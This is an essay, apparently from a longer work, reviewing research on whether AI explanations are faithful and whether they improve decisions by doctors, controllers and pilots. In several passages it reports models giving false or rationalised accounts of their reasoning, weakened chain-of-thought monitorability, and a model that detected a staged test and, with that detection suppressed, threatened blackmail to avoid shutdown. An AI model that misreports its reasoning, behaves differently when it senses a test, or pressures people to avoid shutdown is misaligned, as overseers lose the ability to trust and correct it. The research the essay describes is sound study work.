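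The design resembles the stockings experiment, in which position influenced people's choices but nobody gave it as a reason. In medicine the hint would often come from the user. Suppose a doctor types in a case and adds that she suspects a clot in the lung. The chatbot would otherwise have suggested pneumonia, but it agrees with her and cites the fast pulse and the swollen leg. She takes this as a second opinion, even though her own suspicion prompted it.

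*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what the test measures, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint might prompt the model to reconsider option C and write out an argument that really does lead it to choose C. The explanation would then be incomplete, as most explanations are, but what it included would be true. It would still leave out what the doctor with the suspected clot most needed to know. Even so, a 25% rate of mentioning the hint doesn't mean that the reasoning in the other 75% of cases was invented.

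The result also depends on who is reading. One judge might count "The professor may have a point" as a mention, while another might not. Most users never see the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines open-weight models and describes a divergence between their thinking text and the answers that follow. If the thinking text mentions a hint and the answer doesn't, a researcher may count the model as faithful even though a patient who sees only the answer doesn't learn about the hint.

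Hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without them. One test is to ask a model whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. If it answers yes both times, with a tidy argument each time, it can't have been following the facts in both, so at least one argument is a rationalisation. A reader can see this without knowing what caused the answers.

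Another approach is to alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been corrupted, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. The researchers found large differences between tasks, so a model may rely on its chain of thought for one type of question but not for another.

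Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes. But OpenAI adds that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

A machine can give a good answer and explain it incorrectly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune computer systems and explain why their changes worked. Where the relevant causes were hard to observe, the models' changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. Where the causes were easy to observe, the explanations were correct more often than the changes succeeded, by about the same margin. The explanations were equally coherent in both kinds of task. The study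 tested only those two kinds, and the explanations were about the computer systems, not the models themselves.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes comparing models that explain people's choices with a narrator that is given each choice and makes up reasons for it. The same comparison would work for a model's account of its own decisions. Researchers could give a second model the patient's notes and the first model's diagnosis, and ask it for reasons. If those reasons are just as good, then the first model's reasons, however sensible, are no evidence that it can report how it reached the diagnosis.

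### Models trained to hold known preferences

The planted-hint test measures whether a model mentions an influence without being asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested what a model can report when asked directly. Their experiment is the closest machine counterpart to the studies that compare the weights doctors claim to use with the weights inferred from their judgements. Doctors in those studies may simply have repeated what every doctor learns to say, a problem that this experiment solves and those studies could not.

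The solution was to give the models preferences that nobody would guess. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to +100 for each attribute. A character chose whichever option had the higher total of

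ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where each ω is a weight and each o is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and one flat beats the other by half a unit on both. Its advantage is 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 40 = 20, so he takes it, although the extra space counts against it. The random draw made a taste for cramped flats as likely as a taste for large ones.

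They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 example choices for each character. The examples showed the options and the choice but not the weights. Afterwards each model made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used a standard statistical method to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had mostly worked.

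To get the self-reports, the researchers asked each model to imagine being a character, such as Macbeth, choosing between two flats, and to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They repeated this ten times per character and averaged the replies. Each query started a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier choices and infer the weights from them, as an outside observer could.

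| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, with no training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row compares the original models' guesses with the weights that the trained models were using. The guesses barely matched those weights, so common sense cannot explain the trained models' partial success in describing them. The original models play the same part as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, but those observers' answers closely matched the answers of the people who had read about the job applicants.

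For the bottom row, the researchers showed each model the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The improvement also extended to preferences the researchers had not planted. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to supply from their general knowledge, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

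Because the weights ran from −100 to +100, a model could do well just by knowing which attributes counted for an option and which counted against it. A model that reported only the direction, as +50 or −50, would have a correlation of about 0.87 if it was always right and about 0.54 if it was right about four times in five. The models gave graded numbers, so this comparison doesn't describe what they did, but it suggests that a model could score 0.54 while making many serious mistakes. However, 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in the estimate lower the correlation, so the reports may be somewhat more accurate than 0.54 indicates.

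Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80, in the study of everyday choices by Morris and colleagues, and conclude that models can report their weights about as accurately as humans. That conclusion seems too quick, because other studies of people have found much lower correlations. The closest machine figure came after the researchers had shown the models dozens of correct answers, which nobody did for the people. Getting the direction right is also less of an achievement for a doctor judging urgency, since she already knows that low oxygen, confusion and fast breathing all point the same way. A correlation of 0.7 would mean that she had described their relative importance roughly correctly, whereas a model could reach 0.7 largely by knowing what Macbeth likes and dislikes.

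Comparing the methods is more informative than comparing the scores. Researchers can't give a doctor a random policy, such as a firm belief that fever makes treatment less urgent, and then test whether she can describe it. They also can't erase her memory between the decision and the question. The experiment on models shows that a decision-maker can have some accurate knowledge of how it weighs different factors without getting that knowledge from a textbook or from watching itself. Among people, only the comparison with informed observers has come close to showing this.

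Plunkett and colleagues don't show how the models do this, and they leave open whether the models' reports draw on any access to their own internal workings. The training that made Macbeth's choices favour high ceilings may, as a side effect, have made the model more likely to write that Macbeth likes high ceilings. A reliable side effect would be good enough for a hospital. But the researchers tested only choices between options with a few listed attributes, and the effect might not extend to other kinds of decision, such as a diagnosis from free text.

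Like the weights doctors claim to use, the reports are global explanations and may not fit a particular case. They also don't cover confidence. Griot and colleagues (2025) found that language models lacked the ability to tell when their medical answers were wrong, but a model could have that ability and still be very poor at describing its reasons.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers who inspect a model's internals can check its explanation of an answer against the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which the two differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One internal path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying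 the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but had to learn to add without a text to copy. If so, the same could happen with diagnosis. Medical textbooks explain why a rash and a stiff neck suggest meningitis, and a model that has read them can give that explanation whether or not it reached the diagnosis that way. Some of the doctors who described their prescribing in Harries's studies may have done something similar.

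In the same work, researchers also found that a model sometimes gave false accounts of its calculations. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out steps that matched its internal computation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes said it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead there. This is stronger evidence than a model's failure to mention a hint, because it shows that the stated reasoning is false, not just incomplete.

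In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of a language model, using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then drew a graph of which features led to which. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Because the graph describes the imitation, they checked it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The two steps were only part of how the model reached Austin, because it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas.

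This method covers very little of the model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. Even in those cases, they say, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In 2025 it took a few hours of human work to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words, and a hospital's notes on one patient can run to many thousands of words.

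A newer method is much cheaper to apply. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for activity that makes a model more likely to write a given word at some later point. For each stage of the network they calculate

J = the average of ∂(activity at the last stage) / ∂(activity at this stage)

over a thousand varied texts. The matrix J translates what is happening midway into the words it would tend to produce, and the researchers read off the words at the top of the list. They call the tool the Jacobian lens. In one example, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for ant, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

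This might help in a medical case where a user writes that he has taken some Tylenol and that all his pain is gone. With a dose of 1,000 mg, the lens shows "safe" and "maximum" at that point. With 8,000 mg, it shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" before the user has finished his message. If the reply then failed to mention the dose, an inspector would know that the model had detected the danger and that the omission was not caused by missing information about overdoses.

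The lens also helps to explain why a model's account of itself can go wrong. Gurnee and colleagues split the activity for a concept into the part their lens can read, which was only 6 or 7% of the total, and the rest. Swapping the readable part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at equal strength. A model's verbal reports therefore seem to draw on a small part of what it represents.

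A language model's report of what it is doing can depend on a part of the network that some of its other work does not need. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped its readable internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Someone relying on the model's answer would have wrongly expected the continuation to be in French.

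An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly parallels the one with the switched photographs. The researchers found questions on which the model had a clear preference, such as animal welfare against cheap food, and then wrote the opening of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When the researchers forced a factual error instead, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. Unlike most of the people with the wrong photograph, the model showed signs of having registered the switch, because the word "BUT" rose sharply in the lens. None of this appeared in the reply, so a reader would have seen a confident defence of a choice the model had not made. Perhaps the model treats the opening as settled because its training rewards it for continuing a text smoothly, but the reasons it gave would be no more accurate for that.

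When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the readable activity, the model got much worse at school maths problems it had to answer at once, but its performance fell much less if it could write out its working. The written steps apparently replaced some of the reasoning the model would otherwise have done internally. Performance on multiple-choice questions hardly fell either way. This would fit with Lanham and colleagues' finding that tasks differ in how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and it suggests that a chain of thought is more trustworthy when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without one.

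About 25 of the lens's patterns are active at any moment, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. Readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise. The lens names single words, so it can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how the model connects them, and some readings make no sense to anyone. A hospital would most want to use the lens on quick recognition, like spotting a dangerous rash, but those decisions may well make the least use of the activity that the lens can read. Anthropic did this research on its own models, but it has published the code and a demonstration on models that outsiders can inspect, so other groups can check whether the results hold elsewhere.

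### Replaying a case and changing one fact

People can learn much about a model without examining its internal workings. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to advise on admissions. It recommends admitting a 72-year-old woman and gives the reasons "low oxygen and age". The hospital has saved the exact version of the model and all its input, including hidden instructions from the software company. Because such models usually pick their words partly at random, staff run the case 200 times, then another 200 times with one fact changed. The figures here are invented.

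| Version of the case | Runs that recommend admission |
|---|---|
| Original | 96% |
| Normal oxygen | 41% |
| Aged 60 instead of 72 | 95% |
| Lives with her daughter instead of alone | 62% |

Oxygen affected the model's decision, which matches its explanation. Age had no detectable effect in 200 runs, since a one-point gap is well within chance. Living alone had a considerable effect but was missing from the explanation. The nearest equivalent test for a doctor is to show her invented patients, or the same slide again months later, as in the pathologists' study. But she may remember the slide, be more tired, or have changed her mind about the disease in the meantime.

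Thousands of different cases can also put a limit on rare mistakes. If a model never once recommends sending home a patient with crushing chest pain in 3,000 varied and independent cases, the true rate in cases like those is very probably below 1 in 1,000. (The rule of thumb for a 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

Changing one fact at a time can mislead, even with a model as simple as the admission score. A patient who has low oxygen, is over 65 and is confused scores 4 points and is admitted. If he were younger or not confused, he would score 3 and still be admitted. A tester who changed only one of these facts at a time would conclude that neither age nor confusion made a difference, but if he were both younger and not confused, the patient would score 2 and go home. To find every such case, the tester has to try all the combinations of findings, and 20 yes-or-no findings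 have over a million.

Some changes also produce patients who couldn't exist. If a tester raises the oxygen reading to normal but leaves in the nurse's note that the woman is blue and gasping, the model may respond to the contradiction. If he edits the note as well, he has changed two things and can't isolate the effect of the oxygen reading. He can also vary only what he thinks of, as with asthma in the pneumonia records.

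These tests also don't show how the model reached its answer. A tester who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a thousand sums would see correct totals, but could not tell from them whether the model had used the two parallel paths or the school method. This may not matter to a patient who wants to know whether her oxygen made the difference. It does matter for predicting what will happen outside the range of the tests, where two methods that have always agreed may give different answers.

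A model may also behave differently because it has detected a test. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When the researchers switched off those patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. A thousand patient cases that differ in only one detail could look just as staged. Hospitals can reduce this risk by building the variants from real notes, but can't be sure they have removed it.

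Replaying a decision requires the model that made it. A hospital that runs its own network and leaves it unchanged can repeat a decision years later, for example if a family sues. A hospital that rents a chatbot over the internet depends on the provider to keep the model available, and providers regularly retire old versions.

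## Whether explanations improve the decisions of those who rely on them

Suppose a hospital's network recommends which patients to admit and which to send home, and is right about 90 in every 100. A doctor makes the final decision. Without explanations, she follows 80 of the 90 right recommendations and overrules 4 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 84 right decisions. When the hospital adds explanations that she finds convincing, she follows 88 of the right recommendations but overrules only 1 of the wrong ones, so she makes 89 right decisions.

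Her accuracy has risen even though she is worse at catching the network's mistakes. If she keeps the same habits at a hospital where the network is right only 60 times in 100, she will make about 63 correct decisions in 100 with the explanations and 69 without them.

A study of explanations can measure at least four things: how accurate people's decisions are, how many of the machine's errors they catch, how confident they feel, and how willing they are to use the machine. Confidence and willingness are the easiest to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. But both can rise while decisions stay the same or get worse.

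### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. Malcom and Smith describe the trial in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

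Each clinician saw two patients without help, three with ratings from a reasonably accurate model, and three with ratings from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for instance, rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy of their diagnoses |
|---|---|
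| No model | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% |

The biased models harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the standard model helped them. If these averages are right, clinicians without heat maps would be better off with no model once it misled them in more than about one case in five. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimated benefit of heat maps against the biased models was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm.

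The heat maps failed even though some of them highlighted areas of low bone density in patients over 80, a clue that the model was responding to age and not to the lungs. To use that clue, a clinician who saw a bright patch over a bone had to work out that the model was picking up bone density, that low bone density is a sign of age, and that age had driven the rating. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A sentence such as "rated high because the patient is over 80" might have worked better, but the trial didn't test one.

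The participants were answering a survey, not treating patients, and three cases gave them little chance to learn a biased model's pattern of errors. Clinicians who used the same model every day might notice that it kept diagnosing pneumonia in elderly patients, or they might stop checking its output.

### Later trials in medicine

Newer studies also find that accurate AI advice helps and that adding a heat map makes little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a saliency heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from the map was too small to distinguish from chance, and it might only reflect another look at the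 scan, since the map always came last.

The review rated only eight of its studies, fewer than one in six, as having a low risk of bias, and some of those eight didn't measure decisions. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM heat maps as highly understandable and trustworthy. In another, 118 people without medical expertise found counterfactual explanations easier to understand, more satisfying and more trustworthy than two other kinds. Their ratings are evidence of acceptance, but don't show whether a doctor would catch more errors.

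Other recent trials compare AI help with no help, so they can't show what an explanation contributes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) reports a similar improvement, from 64% to 75%, among physicians and medical students who diagnosed ear problems from images. The researchers made up the AI's advice, which was right for 18 images and wrong for three. Even without advice, participants did worse on those three images than on the others, and the gap was wider when they saw the advice. Their average still rose because so little of the advice was wrong.

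There is less evidence on explanations written by language models. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues, who gave people several kinds of explanation for AI diagnoses of skin conditions, including some written by a language model. Lay people became more likely to accept the AI's answer uncritically, while experienced primary care doctors became better at resisting wrong advice. Presumably the doctors could compare the explanation with what they saw on the skin, which lay people are not trained to do.

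Researchers can test whether people use the content of an explanation by altering the explanation while leaving the machine's advice unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test in which clinicians saw a list of the patient details behind each recommended insulin dose. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled how much each detail had supposedly contributed, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians benefit as much from a shuffled list as from a real one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. However, ten cases are few, and the researchers combined the accuracy of the dose and the clinician's confidence into one score, so a clinician who became more confident in the same dose could count as having benefited.

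Wrong advice also does harm when it seems to come from a person. Lack and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave physicians advice on diagnosing patients from X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but physicians with less expertise in the task didn't. Wrong advice made the diagnoses less accurate under either label. So people can rate a machine's advice poorly and still be misled by it.

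### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a safe distance apart, often with little time to read. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested a visual explanation with 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. A program searched many route changes and proposed the one it scored best. In the "black box" version, participants saw the new routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other version added a heat map built from the routes the program had tried, with safe changes in green and dangerous ones in red.

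Unlike a heat map of an X-ray, this picture shows what would happen to the aircraft on a different course. A controller who wonders why the program didn't turn a flight left can see that the area to its left is red, and she could check this against the radar display.

With the heat map, the controllers' brain activity indicated slightly lower mental workload, and they said they were more willing to use the tool, though this second result was only just statistically significant. The heat map did not detectably change how much they thought the tool would improve their work. In interviews, the students generally preferred the heat map, but the experts ended up favouring the black box. The experts worried that the coloured areas would clutter the screen and hide important information, and saw more use for heat maps in training and planning. The questionnaires showed no such split, though with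 21 participants the study could easily have missed one.

Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could reduce errors, but they didn't count errors. They measured workload and acceptance, neither of which shows whether a controller would notice a dangerous proposal. Some of the interviews suggest a risk here, because controllers, especially students, sometimes began to doubt themselves when the program's solution differed from their own.

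Controllers also seem to want most explanations so that they can account for their decisions afterwards. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), eight licensed controllers imagined that an AI system had proposed a way to resolve a conflict between aircraft, and considered 11 reasons for wanting an explanation. All eight wanted one for writing a report, and seven wanted one for telling a supervisor why they had acted. They were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own assessment. Skipping the explanation in those cases would save time in a busy sector, but if the controller and the system had made the same mistake, the controller might not ask for the explanation that could reveal it.

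Whether the advice resembles what the controller would have done may matter more than whether the machine explains it. In earlier experiments, Westin, Borst and Hilburn recorded how controllers resolved conflicts, then showed them disguised replays of their own solutions as a machine's advice. The controllers accepted these more often than a colleague's contrasting solutions, though they rejected some of their own.

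A later European project, MAHALO, varied how closely the advice fitted the controller and how much the display revealed about the automation. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the fit affected outcomes such as acceptance and workload, but the amount revealed did not. A manufacturer that wanted only acceptance could therefore build a machine that imitates each controller, without explanations. But such a machine would tend to overlook the same things as the controller, who would then be badly placed to catch its errors.

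### Helping pilots without recommending an airport

Pilots who have to divert sometimes have only minutes to choose an airport. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested whether a system could help them choose without telling them where to go. They put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with a tablet that listed the surrounding airports with their weather, runways and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Each pilot handled three emergencies with one of four versions of the system.

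In the third and most revealing emergency, the pilots learned about an hour before landing in Hamburg that a power cut had closed the airport. The versions of the system that made recommendations ranked Hanover first. Hanover is close to Hamburg and has good ground connections, but every other flight bound for Hamburg might divert there too, and it filled up when something similar really happened. The system had no traffic data. The table shows how many of the eight pilots in each group chose Hanover without considering the other traffic.

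| Version | What it added to the list of airports | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | Nothing | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports, with problems marked in yellow or red | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Problems marked in yellow or red, including during normal flight, but no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Marked problems during normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

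Only the difference between recommendations and the plain list was statistically significant, and the differences among the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. The study also had no group that saw recommendations without the coloured marks, so it doesn't show whether the marks improved or worsened the results.

Still, the pilots who relied too much on the recommendations had a fairly good explanation of them. They could see the criteria and which airports failed them, and the researchers had told them that the AI ignored anything missing from the table. Six of the eight overlooked the traffic anyway. An explanation of what a system considered doesn't draw attention to what it left out, so users have to think of that themselves. Two of the three pilots in that group who ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options did think of the traffic.

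The coloured marks also caused a smaller problem. The system used red to mark slightly wet runways at Berlin and elsewhere. Pilots with the plain list mostly dismissed the wet runways as unimportant. Many pilots who saw the red marks agreed, but still found the colour hard to ignore.

Continuous support didn't slow pilots down, although the researchers had expected it to. After an engine failure, pilots decided about 85 to 120 seconds faster with any of the three AI versions than with the plain list. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with continuous support plus recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. Many of the pilots with continuous support had already picked an airport in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots without continuous support had to start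 from the recommendation and check it.

In interviews, 17 pilots wanted to know what the figures included, such as whether the fuel remaining on arrival counted the final reserve. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport. One pilot wanted to decide before seeing the machine's recommendation. He or she compared this to crew discussions, where a captain who names his preferred airport and asks for objections will usually hear none, and so should let the first officer speak first. Zhang and colleagues note that making people decide first has reduced overreliance in other experiments, but that users tend to dislike it.

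### Why people ask less of human experts

Patients rarely ask a radiologist how she reads a scan, perhaps partly because they think they already know. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested this in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), with three experiments of about 400 people each, recruited online. Some participants considered how a judge predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, how a recruiter assesses a video interview, or how a radiologist diagnoses a disease from a scan. Others considered an algorithm that does the same job. All of them rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), but half had to explain it in detail first.

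| Decision-maker | Understanding, rated straight away | Understanding, rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who hadn't tried to explain anything thought they understood the human much better than the algorithm. Trying to explain the process lowered the ratings for both, but more for the human, so most of the gap disappeared. Participants received no information about judges or radiologists in the meantime, so the ratings apparently fell because participants found out how little they could explain.

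Bonezzi and colleagues think that when people don't know how someone else makes a decision, they assume that person reasons as they would. If I had to decide whether a defendant was dangerous, I would look at his record and his attitude, so I assume the judge does too. I'm less ready to assume that an algorithm does.

To test the idea, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting reoffending and told others that they are bad at it. Participants who were told that people are good at it felt they understood their own judgement better. They also overestimated their understanding of the judge more. Their ratings of that understanding fell by 1.38 points after they tried to explain, compared with 0.48 in the other group. Overestimates for the algorithm didn't differ reliably between the groups. In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed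 from a radiologist overestimated their understanding of her less.

These experiments measured how well people felt they understood, and the evidence for an "illusion" is how far that feeling fell after a difficult writing task. Some participants may simply have become more modest. Even if patients are wrong to think they understand radiologists, they may have other good reasons for asking less of them than of machines, including the radiologist's licence and ability to answer follow-up questions. The results weaken one common reason for treating people and machines differently, which is that the human's decision seems easier to understand.

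In five experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people had the same false sense that they understood doctors (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, 2021). They argue that this false sense and the feeling that algorithms are impossible to understand make people reluctant to use medical AI. In results from a poster by Cadario (2020), people rated their understanding of the human provider at 5.31 out of 7 and of the algorithm at 4.20. After an intervention to improve understanding, the ratings were 5.79 and 5.71. Willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.61 to 5.31, level with willingness to use the human provider.

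This could help patients if the algorithm is accurate and they were avoiding it for no good reason. But the poster's figures cover only how people felt and what they intended to do. Someone who feels she understands an algorithm as well as she understands her doctor may understand neither, and would probably be just as willing to use an inaccurate one.

### Whether language models should give users reasons

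Chatbots give reasons so fluently that they could produce this feeling in almost anyone. Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking for those reasons. They accept that developers may keep using a chain of thought because it can make a model's answers more accurate and easier to monitor, but they object to presenting it to users as an explanation.

Much of Lack and colleagues' argument is about how a model's explanation is worded. A model that writes "First, I identify the relevant variables" sounds like someone thinking, and users start to treat it as a reasoner. That alone wouldn't make them defer to it, since people don't take every reasoner's advice. But many people also believe that computers are more objective and more capable than they are. Users who hold both beliefs may let the machine's reasons replace their own judgment, when they should treat them as one more piece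 of evidence. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants, shown an explanation that contradicted known medical facts, concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

They also warn that users will generalise too far. A person who can discuss pneumonia intelligently usually knows about other areas of medicine too, so a doctor may assume the same of a program that has been shown to work only on pneumonia.

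Like the reliability-first philosophers, Lack and colleagues would rather give doctors good clinical studies of how well the system performs and where it tends to fail. They would prefer this even if the system's explanations were faithful, because a model can faithfully explain a wrong answer, and they know of no evidence that such an explanation leads users to reject it. Doctors also have to combine the system's output with the examination, the patient's wishes and everything else they know.

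The trial with biased models supports the point about faithfulness, since heat maps that correctly pointed to a bias didn't help the clinicians. However, Lack and colleagues report no new experiment, and they say the evidence for excessive deference outside medicine is largely anecdotal. The medical evidence they cite is mostly about older kinds of explanation, but Xu and colleagues' experiments included explanations from a language model, and the experienced doctors performed fairly well with them.

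A doctor could also reply that a chatbot's reasons can give her a possible justification for its answer, even if they had nothing to do with how it reached that answer. Suppose the chatbot suggests that a breathless patient has a clot in the lung, citing a pulse of 118 and a swollen left calf. The doctor can look at the leg. If it isn't swollen, she has caught an error. If it is, she can weigh that evidence for the diagnosis herself. If the chatbot had said only "clot in the lung", she would have had nothing to check.

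This reply works best for reasons that include facts about the case. A heat map of an X-ray contains no such facts to verify, whereas anyone can check the controllers' red and green areas against the positions of the aircraft. The reply also works only for people who have the ability and time to check. The doctor can examine a calf, but a patient at home may not know what counts as swollen. Even people who could check often don't. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to its sources.

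Even a careful check of an explanation can miss what it leaves out, which is how the pilots went wrong. Hanover would have been a poor choice even if every fact the system gave about it had been correct. Similarly, a chatbot may mention the patient's pulse and calf but leave out that she broke her leg last month, which would explain the swelling. So the doctor needs to take the patient's history herself before she reads the chatbot's reasons, or at least ask what would count against its answer.

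Banning chatbots from giving reasons would protect users who believe whatever they read, but it would also take a useful check away from users who test what they are told. Experienced clinicians are probably more likely than patients to test what they are told, which is an argument for different rules for the two groups. A hospital could study its own staff fairly cheaply by giving doctors a set of cases in which the chatbot is wrong, showing the reasons to a random half of the doctors, and counting how many of the errors each half catches.

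## What regulators require of machines, pilots and doctors

Regulators decide who and what may make life-or-death decisions. A hospital can choose whether its doctors see a chatbot's reasons, for example, but it can't let an unlicensed surgeon operate. Regulators' rules show how much explanation they demand in practice. The table compares those demands at three moments, as of early October 2026. The examples for doctors are mainly from the UK, and those for machines are from the United States and the European Union.

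| | Pilots | Doctors | AI in aircraft | AI in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone may decide | Licence, type rating, medical examination, regular simulator checks | Degree, licensing examinations, supervised training, periodic renewal | A safety argument based on the design; AI-specific rules still at the proposal stage | Evidence of safety and effectiveness for medical devices; a US exemption for some software whose basis a clinician can review |
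| At the time of the decision | Short messages to crew and controllers; no reasons for passengers | Material risks and alternatives for the patient; written notes | Information that lets the crew understand the system and intervene | Information for the clinician; for the patient, an EU right to an explanation in a few uses |
| After harm | Flight recorders, interviews, a public investigation | Openness with the patient; complaints and lawsuits | The same investigation as for the crew | Reports of serious incidents; in the EU, event logs once the delayed duties apply |

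### Licences and certificates

The captain of a European airliner needs an airline transport licence, which requires at least 1,500 hours of flying, and a type rating for the aircraft model. In the flying test, the examiner mostly judges performance. The candidate should generally stay within 100 feet of the correct height and, with all engines working, within 5 knots of the correct speed. The type rating lasts a year, and airlines normally test their pilots in a simulator every six months.

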